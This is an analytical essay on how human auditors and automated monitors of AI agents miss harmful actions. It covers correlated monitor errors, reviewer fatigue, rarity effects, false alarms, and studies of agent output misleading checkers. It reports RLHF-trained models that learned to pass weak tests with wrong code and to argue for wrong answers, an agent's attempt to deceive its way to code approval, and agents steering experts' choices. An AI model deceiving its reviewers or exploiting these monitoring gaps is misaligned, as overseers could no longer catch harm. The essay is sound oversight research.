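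The effect can be large. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail. Five voting versions would cut the failure rate more than 100,000-fold if they failed independently, but in this illustration they cut it about a hundredfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty varied because there was little data at the time.

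Several monitors can all miss the same harmful action more often than their individual miss rates suggest, because some actions are harder for every monitor to catch. Suppose three quarters of harmful actions are blatant and each monitor misses 5% of them, while the remaining quarter are subtle and each monitor misses 65% of those. Each monitor catches 80% of harmful actions overall. If the monitors' misses are independent within each group, three monitors together miss 6.9% of harmful actions, rather than the 0.8% expected if their misses were independent across all actions. Nearly all of the missed actions are subtle.

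The auditor's mistakes matter less if they fall on the same actions that the monitors tend to miss. Suppose the auditor recognises 80% of blatant harms and 40% of subtle ones, which is still 70% overall. The system then catches 67.2% of harmful actions, compared with 65.2% if the auditor recognised 70% of both types. The system catches an action only if both a monitor and the auditor succeed, so it misses fewer when they fail on the same actions.

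Yang's results show how much real monitors' errors can overlap. Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Pairing one of those models with the rules, which search an action's text for 174 patterns, worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

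Yang also calculates how many independent layers would miss as much as each combination. When referrals don't count as catches, any two models are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four are equivalent to only 1.65. The rules plus one model are equivalent to about two.

Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the models' overlap comes from some actions being harder than others, depending on how difficulty is measured. The rules aren't a general solution, since they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and other areas they weren't written for. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the rules, but someone who knew the patterns could probably do so easily.

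AI-written programs also have overlapping failures. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of one program. Diversity helped, but many versions still failed on the same inputs.

### When more flags catch less harm

So far, the auditor's recognition rate has stayed at 70% however many flags arrive. If it falls as flags increase, extra monitoring can raise the combined failure rate.

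In this invented example, a company can choose how many flags its monitors raise each week, F, by moving their thresholds. The share of harmful actions flagged is F ÷ (F + 50), which rises more and more slowly as F grows. The auditors read every flag, but the share of flagged harmful actions they recognize starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points for every 100 flags a week.

| Flags a week | Harm flagged | Flagged harm recognised | Harm caught |
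|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 87.5% | 44% |
| 100 | 67% | 85% | 57% |
| 250 | 83% | 77.5% | 65% |
| 500 | 91% | 65% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 40% | 38% |

The best setting is about 250 flags. At 1,000 flags, the monitors find nearly twice as much harm as at 50, but the system as a whole catches less.

More flags raise the catch rate as long as the share of harm flagged rises by a larger percentage than recognition falls. Going from 250 flags to 500 produces a 9% relative increase in the flagged share but cuts recognition by 16%, so the catch rate falls. If recognition didn't depend on the number of flags, the catch rate would have no peak and would level off near the auditor's ceiling.

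A noisy monitor is therefore a problem even if the auditors read every flag it raises, because its false positives make them worse at recognising real flags from all the other monitors.

Turan simulates this with a reviewer who is perfect up to a certain number of cases, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer sees agent actions from a set of 125, mostly chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy is to refer 72% of the actions, which lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, while referring everything lets 39% through. With a capacity of ten, the safest policy lets 56% through, and referring everything lets 69% through.

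About two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous. Almost none are in ordinary traffic, so the safest share to refer there would probably be far lower than 72%.

The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who use a more detailed curve in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. The reviewer's accuracy first improves as they warm up, then falls slowly, then quickly, and finally settles at a low level. In one example, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and drops to 50%. They trained a system to decide which cases to hand to the person, based partly on how many that person had already handled. This system was more accurate than systems that assume people never tire.

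The warm-up phase suggests that auditors can also have too few cases to perform well. Zhang and colleagues assume that people recover overnight, so performance in their model depends on the number of cases in one session. A company might therefore do better to spread 250 flags over five days than to review them all on Friday.

Both models assume the shape of the curve and simulate the people, so they show that a best number of flags can exist, but not what it is for any real team. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test that offers some support. With false positives held at 1%, having people review only selected cases raised the catch rate by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything.

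### What a second auditor can fix

When an auditor catches only 70% of the harmful actions they see, an obvious remedy is to have a second person examine the same cases. If either can raise the alarm and their errors are independent, together they miss only 9% of those actions. With three monitors, this raises the system's catch rate from 69.4% to 90.3%.

This works well against random slips, such as skipping a line in a long log, because a colleague is unlikely to skip the same line. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) notes that several studies of breast-cancer screening have found that two readers detect more cancers than one. A colleague can therefore correct at least some of a single reader's misses.

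Adding a second auditor works poorly against blind spots that both auditors share. If the training manual doesn't mention that a certain type of file can contain passwords, everyone who learned from it may approve an agent that copies such a file. An agent's plausible explanation for a harmful command can also persuade both auditors, because it is part of the record they both read.

Suppose the first auditor misses 30% of harmful actions, 20 points because of blind spots that the second auditor shares and 10 points because of random slips. The second auditor then catches most of the actions missed through slips but none of those in the shared blind spots. Together they miss 21.25% of the harmful actions they review, more than twice the 9% that independence would predict. A third similar auditor would lower this only to about 20.2%. This is the beta-factor model again, with auditors in place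 of pumps and a β of two thirds.

A company can test whether two auditors tend to miss the same cases by giving both the same set of known harmful cases, without letting them confer. Suppose each auditor misses 30%. If about 9% of the cases get past both, the auditors are mostly making independent slips, and second readings are worth paying for. If over 20% of the cases get past both, the auditors need different training or different evidence. For example, one auditor could see only the commands and their effects, without the agent's account of why it ran them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that checks can fail together if they share a data source or a mistaken assumption.

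The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. Eckhardt and Lee found that a majority vote is less reliable than a single voter on inputs that would defeat more than half of the possible voters. If an explanation would fool 60% of auditors, one auditor approves the action 60% of the time, a majority of three approves it 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. If any one of three auditors can stop the action, it gets through only 22% of the time, but this rule also stops more harmless work.

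If auditors are already working at full capacity, reading every case twice halves the number of cases they can read.

### Ways around the ceiling

A blocking monitor can raise the system above the auditor's 70% ceiling because it stops harmful actions without the auditor. Suppose one stops half of all harmful actions, and the three flag-only monitors and the auditor catch the same share of the rest as before. The system then stops or catches 84.7% of harmful actions.

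The gain is smaller if the blocker stops mostly blatant actions, as it probably does. In the example with blatant and subtle harms, a blocker that stops two thirds of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones raises the total from 67.2% to 77.3%. The auditor would have caught most of those blatant actions anyway, though perhaps too late to prevent the damage. If a person can approve actions the monitor has blocked, the system depends on human judgment again.

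The formula covers one week at a time, so it also leaves out the later benefits of auditors improving the monitors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has human reviewers calibrate the automated layers as well as give the final verdict. An hour spent on a false positive is useful if it leads someone to fix the monitor, because the fix could remove hundreds of similar flags the following week.

But corrections can also pass the auditor's mistakes on to the monitors. If an auditor wrongly dismisses a type of harm and the company adjusts its monitors to match, they will stop flagging it, and it will no longer reach the queue, where a more careful colleague might have noticed it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in programs with several versions, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more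 alike. A company could leave one monitor uncorrected, so that its errors remain different from the auditors', and accept its extra false positives.

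## Experiments on how well people catch rare dangerous actions

The calculations above assumed a 70% recognition rate. In the largest experiment on people approving an AI agent's commands, the rate was 13.6%. The participants weren't auditors, so their result can't simply replace the 70%. But they had to spot one dangerous action in a long run of harmless ones, much as auditors do.

### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

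Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people whose coding agent repeatedly asks for permission keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users accept well over 90% of its permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made its blocking classifier the default replacement for most of these prompts and published a test of how much protection human approval had provided.

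A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic compared it with the classifier's decision on the same command.

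The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
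| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, the catch rate would therefore rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If the errors were independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, a count so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Independent errors would produce a count this low less than 1% of the time, but only if the 1,053 commands were separate cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor reused a few dozen, one or two innocent-looking commands could account for much of the overlap.

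The table looks far worse if the classifier can only flag commands and a person makes the decision. Both then have to get it right, which happened in 137 cases, or 13.0%. The same people and the same classifier catch 89.6% of dangerous commands under one arrangement and 13.0% under the other. (This is too pessimistic for a real flag-only system, since a person who knew about the flag would presumably look harder.)

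Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Two months earlier, Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agent actions, and these two figures are a first step toward one. They may overstate the decline, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful than the others from the start.

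### What the testers lacked

The testers differed from a dedicated audit team in ways that probably made them worse at catching bad commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article and "paid developers" in its chart, but nobody had trained them to audit an agent. Their own code was not at stake, and they had no reason to think the exercise was about catching bad commands. An auditor knows that this is the task, and usually has more to read than a single command.

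Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and it didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. This matters because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The engineering post gives a false-positive rate for the classifier, but only for an earlier version. A quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless commands in a set of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, and a slower second check of the blocked commands reduced this to 0.4%.

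The second look also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test built on ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate. The 89% in the August study applies to clearly dangerous commands, which are presumably the easiest for a classifier.

Anthropic's engineers found that in most of its misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A user who asked an agent to "clean up the PR" knows whether they meant to include overwriting the project's history. The testers had no project and few intentions of their own, so the experiment was a poor test of the one kind of knowledge a real user could add. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every command.

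Unfortunately, this doesn't help an auditor much, because someone who reads the transcript the next day doesn't know what the user meant either, unless they ask.

### A game in which a third of the commands were dangerous

People do much better when they expect threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The game warned players about threats, and 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous. The players also chose to play and saw different commands from Anthropic's testers, so expectation alone can't explain the gap.

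Players of the game also often blocked safe commands. They blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

How often players missed a threat depended heavily on its type. They missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35% of commands that reached outside the task, such as one that reads a file of passwords. The command they missed most often, 65% of the time, ran a script with a familiar name. The script's contents, which sent data to an outside server, were visible in the agent's history just above the prompt. This seems like a good reason for auditors to also read what led up to a flagged command.

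### Time on the task

Psychologists have studied the vigilance decrement since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth noticed that radar operators detected less as their watches went on. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* defines it as a fall in the probability of detecting critical events as time on the task increases. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that Mackworth's operators became markedly less accurate within the first half hour of watching a simulated radar display for infrequent signals.

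Mackworth's finding applies more closely to supervising an agent live than to auditing transcripts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An auditor can likewise scroll back through a transcript after a lapse of attention, but someone supervising an agent live can't always do so. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised recordings of a web agent, and letting the video play counted as approval, so anyone whose attention lapsed approved whatever the agent did in the meantime.

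Psychologists also disagree about why vigilance declines. The leading theory is that attention draws on a limited pool of mental resources, which demanding work uses up. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, cites experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and notes that lack of sleep seems to worsen the decline. Other researchers blame boredom, arguing that people have plenty of attention left but it drifts away from a monotonous task. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that the prospect of payment can weaken the decline, which is easier to explain if people had attention to spare. A compromise theory, tested in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, is that people gradually lose control over where their attention goes.

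In August 2026, Robison, Flores and Rudd wrote in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that the field still had no consensus. The dispute matters in practice for an audit team. If auditors run out of mental resources, they need shorter shifts. If they are bored, a change of task or a reason to care might help as much without shortening shifts.

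### Rarity

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, so time on the task can't be the whole explanation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

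*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites tests that also found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rates from real workplaces also include misses with other causes.

When targets become rare, searchers seem to look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also seem to demand stronger evidence before raising the alarm, so both correct and false alarms become less frequent.

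Demanding stronger evidence can be perfectly rational. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, says that an auditor should stop a case when

likelihood ratio > (harmless cases ÷ harmful cases) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in a harmful case than in a harmless one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 when half the cases are harmful and 99 when 1% are.

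Suppose an auditor, like Wolfe's searchers, misses 7% of harmful cases when half of all cases are harmful. Suppose the auditor also needlessly stops 7% of harmless cases, and the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case. If only 100 of 10,000 cases are then harmful, an auditor who keeps the old standard misses 7 harmful cases and needlessly stops 693 harmless ones. An auditor who adopts the standard that minimises total mistakes misses 53 and needlessly stops 12, which cuts the total from 700 to 65 but lets through more than half of the harmful cases.

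On these assumptions, Wolfe's searchers, who missed 30%, moved only part of the way towards the standard that minimises the number of mistakes. But that standard treats a miss and a needless stop as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the right-hand side of the rule is 1 again, and the auditor shouldn't change their standard at all. An auditor who hears complaints about every needless stop, but never hears about the harm they missed, has good reason to act as if a miss matters little.

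### Whether searchers are tired, used to it or saving effort

Experiments with rewards offer some support for this economic view. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal rather than equal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. People can evidently decide to look harder for something rare, but not hard enough to overcome their expectation that it won't be there.

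Wolfe and colleagues' attempts to remove the effect also suggest that haste isn't the main cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes they tried. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't increase detection, and neither did having two people search together. Detection increased only when they mixed in bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done. False alarms also rose, as expected if the bursts had made people accept weaker evidence of a target rather than see targets better.

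The prevalence effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment, similar to one of Wolfe's, in which even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. The researchers suspect their task was too easy, since people made few errors of any kind. If so, the effect may matter little for blatant harms but a great deal for subtle ones, which the monitors also tend to miss.

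Part of the effect may be a motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that in some circumstances people who repeatedly press the key for "nothing there" start pressing it before they have finished looking. A permission prompt with an "approve" button encourages the same habit. Requiring auditors to give a written reason should make this less likely, though they can also get into the habit of writing the same reason each time.

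All of these explanations fit the decline from 17% to 5% that Anthropic found. A tester who had approved 50 harmless prompts had been working longer, had more practice at clicking the same button, and had more reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless. Giving some testers a rest after 50 prompts would help separate the causes, because tired testers should recover, but a rest wouldn't give them any new reason to expect danger.

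The prevalence effect gives a dedicated audit team another reason to start with the runs most likely to be harmful. In the earlier example with three independent monitors, only 0.33% of all flagged runs were harmful, compared with about 23% of those flagged by two or more monitors. Auditors who read this second group separately may recognise more of the harm in it, because harm is no longer rare there. They may miss more of the harm in the remaining flags, where only about one run in 3,000 is harmful. This assumes that results from images hold for transcripts, which take much longer to read and often have no single spot where the harm is visible.

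### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

A monitor that raises many false alarms may also lead people to ignore it. Shlomo Breznitz named this effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984), which describes experiments where researchers threatened people with an electric shock and then called it off, and found that the next threat frightened them less.

Later experiments measured action instead of fear, and found that people also act less often on unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) sounded alarms while people were busy with another task, and most people's response rate roughly matched the alarm's reliability. If an alarm was real a quarter of the time, they answered about a quarter of the alarms. This is a bad strategy for people who can't tell which alarms are real, because they miss about three quarters of the real ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that an automated aid's false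 alarms did more damage than its misses. The false alarms made people slower to act on the aid's alarms and less willing to assume all was well when it gave none.

The effect isn't inevitable. Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for it among US air traffic controllers, who receive automatic alerts when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they showed no sign of neglecting real alerts or responding to them more slowly. They could watch the traffic for themselves, and had often redirected an aircraft before an alert went off.

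An auditor who sees the full transcript is in a similar position to the controllers, while one who sees only a suspicion score and a one-line summary is closer to the people in Bliss's experiment. Unlike either group, auditors have examining flags as their whole job, so they can't reasonably ignore three quarters of them, but they can give most of them only a quick glance. None of these experiments tested whether false positives from one monitor make people careless about flags from another, which is what matters most when several monitors share an auditor.

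### Habit or earned trust

Approval fatigue is harder to identify outside the laboratory, because people who check less may have good reasons. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The study warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust, since it may only reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) still lists it as a hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as a session goes on.

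In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public projects over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

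Yu and colleagues think that habit is the best explanation, because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because better code would also raise approvals and reduce comments, even if everybody read as carefully as before. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Only an experiment that controls the quality of the agents' work can show whether habit or better code explains the change.

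### People checking an agent's work

Three experiments from 2026 tested how well people supervise an agent or check its work. The largest, reported in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies, for example, were associated with fewer problematic actions but didn't improve people's interventions to the same degree. So a company may be able to send its auditors fewer harmful cases by changing how agents work, without making the auditors any better at recognising the rest.

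Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a task closer to the auditor's job, because participants judged runs that had already finished. Twelve employees of a large technology firm decided whether a web agent's answers were correct, using either the standard record of its steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, they took about 230 seconds to find an error instead of 271. Their overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with twelve people. Faster audits let the same budget cover more runs, but a better display may not raise the limit on how accurately auditors can judge them.

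*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people miss problems. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality. People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

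Neither rarity nor idleness can explain this result. Two thirds of the tasks involved some kind of defect, and in 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. But much of that checking consisted of rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Only 35 cases included a relevant test whose result could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the person misread the result. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. People could have found the error by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero, but they had to come up with that test themselves.

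Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An audit team should therefore probably look for people who know the work being audited, even if they have rarely used an agent.

Expecting a defect seems to have helped too, but the effect seems to have faded quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. People also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. By then they had seen how their first three solutions had done, but they had also had more practice.

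Successful checks took 10.8 minutes per task, compared with 5.8 when people missed the defect. This suggests that a company that rates auditors by cases closed per hour could be rewarding those who miss more defects. It doesn't prove that slower audits are better, because some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code.

The company also can't find the bad audits by asking auditors how sure they were. People failed to fix 43 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

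## Experiments on whether AI output can mislead the people checking it

Even a rested auditor who expects danger can approve a harmful action if the evidence is misleading, and much of the evidence in a transcript comes from the agent. In the backup example, the agent might write that the folder it opened to the whole company holds only test data. The auditor could check this claim, but may not take the time when hundreds of other flags are waiting.

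Unlike a tired auditor's mistakes, a misleading account can also fool a second reader. The model that wrote it may write similar accounts for every harmful action it takes.

Suppose a model takes ten harmful actions, the monitors flag them all, and the auditors miss 30% of such cases on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten get through is about six in a million. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the way the model explains itself fools the whole team every time, and that the team otherwise catches everything. The average miss rate is still 30%, but the chance that all ten get through is now 30% too. The chance of missing all ten matters because the company would know to look for the others if it caught even one.

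An explanation should reassure an auditor only if harmless actions come with a convincing explanation more often than harmful ones do. For example, a flagged run might have an 11% chance of being harmful. If 90% of harmless runs and 30% of harmful runs come with a convincing explanation, seeing one lowers the chance of harm to about 4%. If 90% of harmful runs also come with one, the chance stays at 11%. An auditor who learned to trust explanations from a model that explained its harmful runs less convincingly will then close cases too readily.

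An agent may mislead people on purpose. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* reports that in a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get a code change approved by deceptive means and failed. Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer of the fintech company Infineo, told the outlet that most organisations should worry more about overwhelmed reviewers than manipulated ones. He may well be right, although overwhelmed reviewers are presumably also easier to mislead. Models can also mislead people unintentionally.

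### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This can teach the first model to produce work that looks right to the raters but isn't.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead the people checking their output. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The judges had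 three minutes per answer or ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Those judging programs could write and run their own tests.

People approved the models' work more often after the models were trained, but the work had barely improved. Wen and colleagues also measured how often people approved wrong outputs. They call this the false-positive rate, but an auditor would call it the miss rate.

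| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All verdicts in error, before | All verdicts in error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The judges put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs than the untrained model's, spending 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But they usually tried only a few simple tests, and the trained model had learned to write wrong programs that passed them. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so the judges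 depended more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

People recognised about 70% of the wrong programs before training, the same rate assumed for auditors in the earlier calculations, and 52% afterwards. If auditors' recognition rate fell by the same amount, the system with three independent monitors would catch 51.7% of harmful actions instead of 69.8%.

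The effect may well be smaller in an audit, for two reasons. First, the passages were about 5,000 tokens long (well over 3,000 words), so nobody could read one properly in three minutes, and people had to rely on the model's argument. Second, Wen and colleagues did not use human judgments to reward the programming model. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, so it was to be expected that the model would learn to pass simple tests, as it did. They defend this rule by showing that it agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

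In a further experiment, a model rewarded for being correct became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This supports the explanation that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF as such.

Both models had about seven billion parameters and are very weak by current standards. But more recent work suggests that people still rely too much on simple tests. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues did so even though nobody had trained the agent to fool them. Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI developer's warning that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

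A company could recreate Wen's conditions by accident if it used its auditors' verdicts as a training reward. The model would then learn from every harmful action that an auditor had wrongly approved. Keeping the verdicts out of training avoids this, but the company then can't use them to correct the model.

### Experts who adopt an agent's preferences

Wen's judges had little time and no great expertise. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin with 50 professional analysts, who had far more of both. The full paper is called *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

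The analysts used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. For example, they could measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs.

For each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, the agents had to argue for their option without distorting the data and give it up if the evidence went against it.

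The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. We would expect this result if the agent had decided 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest without it. How often they chose the agent's option varied little between choices, from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel.

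Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts only limited protection. Those who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The analysts also seemed largely unaware of this influence. Mediafax reports that 77% of them reused the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% said an argument came from the AI. Just over half of those who answered a final survey considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. A company therefore can't tell from what its auditors say, or from the reasons they write down, whether an agent has persuaded them.

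Both options were always defensible in this trial, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, accepting a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgment. The researchers had deliberately made the agents' preferences strong enough to measure, so ordinary agents may have less influence. The analysts also worked with the agent as a colleague, whereas an auditor has reason to distrust it.

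Still, the cases that companies leave to auditors are often ambiguous, with reasonable arguments for each verdict. If the agent's account determines the verdict in most of them, the audit adds little independent judgment.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The evidence for any effect is borderline. TecnoAndroid reports a one-sided p-value of 0.037 for the simple comparison and 0.069 for the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' backgrounds.

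According to Obozrevatel, the researchers' explanation is that by this stage the analysts could compare numerical results with a fixed standard, a productivity gain of 3–4%. This suggests that auditors would be harder to sway if they had a written rule, such as "any command that gives more people access to customer records is a breach". But the agent had already influenced the choices behind the analysts' numbers. Similarly, an auditor with a perfect rule can still reach the wrong verdict by believing the agent's false claim that a folder contains no customer records.

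The trial also suggests that a second reading is a weaker check when both readers use the same AI. Suppose two analysts work separately, each with an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86% of the time. They will agree on about 76% of choices, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Most of that agreement comes from the model, though to a manager it looks like two experts confirming each other. Auditors who use the same AI assistant to read transcripts could have the same problem, even if they never speak to each other.

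The analysts may still have been better off with an agent than without one. Those with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, and three of the 50 made serious errors of method. Another 11 analysts, who chose to work without AI, took 90 minutes, and six of them made such errors. The second group had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors.

### Wrong hints and political opinions

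Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi tested how deliberately wrong AI suggestions affect people's answers, in experiments with 3,132 participants. They released the results in July 2026, which are described here from TecnoAndroid's summary. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw a wrong suggestion from an AI, far fewer said they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

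An auditor who doesn't know the answer usually passes the case to a specialist or asks the engineer who set the task. An AI-written account that removes the auditor's doubt could therefore do harm even if the auditor would not have reached the right verdict alone. However, the participants were answering questions they found difficult and had nothing like a transcript to check the suggestion against.

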